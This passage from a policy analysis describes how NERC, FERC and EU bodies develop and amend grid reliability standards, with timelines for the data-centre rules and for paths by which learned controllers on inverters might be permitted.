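NERC's recent work on data centres shows how fast this process can run. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported on 16 July 2026 that FERC had directed NERC to file standards for data centres and other computing loads. Six days later, data centres in Northern Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) put the lost load at 3.8 GW, the largest such event in the history of PJM, a system operator in the eastern United States.

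The standards had passed their final ballot by 15 October, about three months after the order. They would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or higher (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

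Three months understates the work, because NERC had a head start. A compliance presentation by PJM (2026) describes a second round of comments on the proposed standards and on the criteria for who must register with NERC. NERC had also issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, as part of a wider plan for large loads, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026). NERC also had to create new categories of registered company, because it did not already regulate data-centre owners. An announcement by NERC (2026) names the categories as Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, and gives 19 August to 18 September as the comment period for the revised rules.

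*NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) includes AI facilities among the sites covered, but these standards govern them only as consumers of electricity. A 60 MW data centre on a 138 kV line would be covered whether it trained neural networks or mined cryptocurrency. The standards would not apply to a learned controller on a single server in a control room, even if it switched lines across a whole state.

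Other standards have taken far longer. FERC issued the order that led to TPL-001-6, the proposed new version of the planning standard, on 19 October 2023. According to the New York State Reliability Council, the industry voted on a draft between 24 April and 4 May 2026, and the final ballot closed that July, 33 months after the order. FERC had spread its deadlines over several years, so the 33 months reflect its schedule as well as NERC's speed.

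A standard also does not take effect as soon as it is approved. FERC approved PRC-029-1, the standard that keeps inverters connected during disturbances, on 24 July 2025, but the first plants did not have to comply until October 2026. NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 312* (2026) records that a revised version won 88 per cent approval in July 2026, before the original had taken effect. FERC's own review can be fairly quick. NERC filed MOD-026-2, the standard for simulation models, on 4 November 2025, according to the Federal Register, and FERC approved it the following February.

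A standard for learned controllers that matched the fastest of these stages would take about 20 months: three from order to final ballot, three or four for FERC's review, and 14 before it took effect. At the pace of TPL-001-6, drafting and voting alone would take nearly three years. The faster schedule would probably require an order from FERC, which the industry cannot vote down.

### NERC's plan for a faster process

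NERC is also changing how it develops standards. Its board accepted a set of recommendations in February 2026, after a year of consultation that MRO's *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase* describes. Under the new process, NERC would set priorities for new standards twice a year, according to Mitchell's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. The industry comment period on the necessary rule changes ran from 26 August to 26 October 2026, with a ballot in the last ten days, according to Texas RE.

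Curry explains in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that a technical committee would examine each request early to confirm that it addressed a real and urgent risk. A body of about 24 members would replace the large pool of voters. Some utilities fear that this would sacrifice quality and broad expertise for speed.

The reform could help a proposal on learned controllers, because a small body could study an unfamiliar statistical argument more closely than hundreds of voters could. It could also hinder one, because the early test of urgency favours problems that have already caused trouble, such as data centres disconnecting from the grid, over requests to allow a new kind of evidence.

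### Changing the rules in Europe

In the EU, the equivalent of a new standard is an amendment to a regulation, and the industry does not vote on it. Anyone with a likely interest in a network code, including system operators and consumers, may send ACER a proposed change. ACER can then send a reasoned proposal to the European Commission, which adopts the change after consultation. Before amending a guideline such as Regulation 2017/1485, which contains the N-1 rule, the Commission consults ACER and the operators' associations.

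This is not necessarily faster. ENTSO-E expected RfG 2.0, the revised generator code, to enter into force about three years after ACER proposed it.

A change to a subordinate method is easier. System operators can propose an amendment, and regulators normally have six months to decide. For a Europe-wide method, the operators try to agree, and if they cannot, they need a majority representing at least 55 per cent of member states and 65 per cent of the EU's population. The probabilistic risk method due by the end of 2027 will follow this procedure, so it could include failure rates for learned controllers without a new regulation. It could not remove the duty to meet the N-1 rule, because that duty is in the regulation itself.

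A national regulator can exempt a single plant from part of the generator code, which is called a derogation, if the owner justifies it with a cost-benefit analysis. The original code also had a scheme for emerging technologies, which gave manufacturers of small generators six months in 2016 to apply for temporary relief. The total capacity under the scheme could not exceed 0.1 per cent of peak load in each synchronous area, the European term for an interconnection.

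That scheme is closed, but a similar limit would suit inverters with learned controllers. On a grid with a peak of 400,000 MW, 0.1 per cent is 400 MW. Continental Europe's operators already keep enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. If a flaw in one policy disconnected all 400 MW at once, the reserve could cover it, and regulators would not need to know how likely the flaw was.
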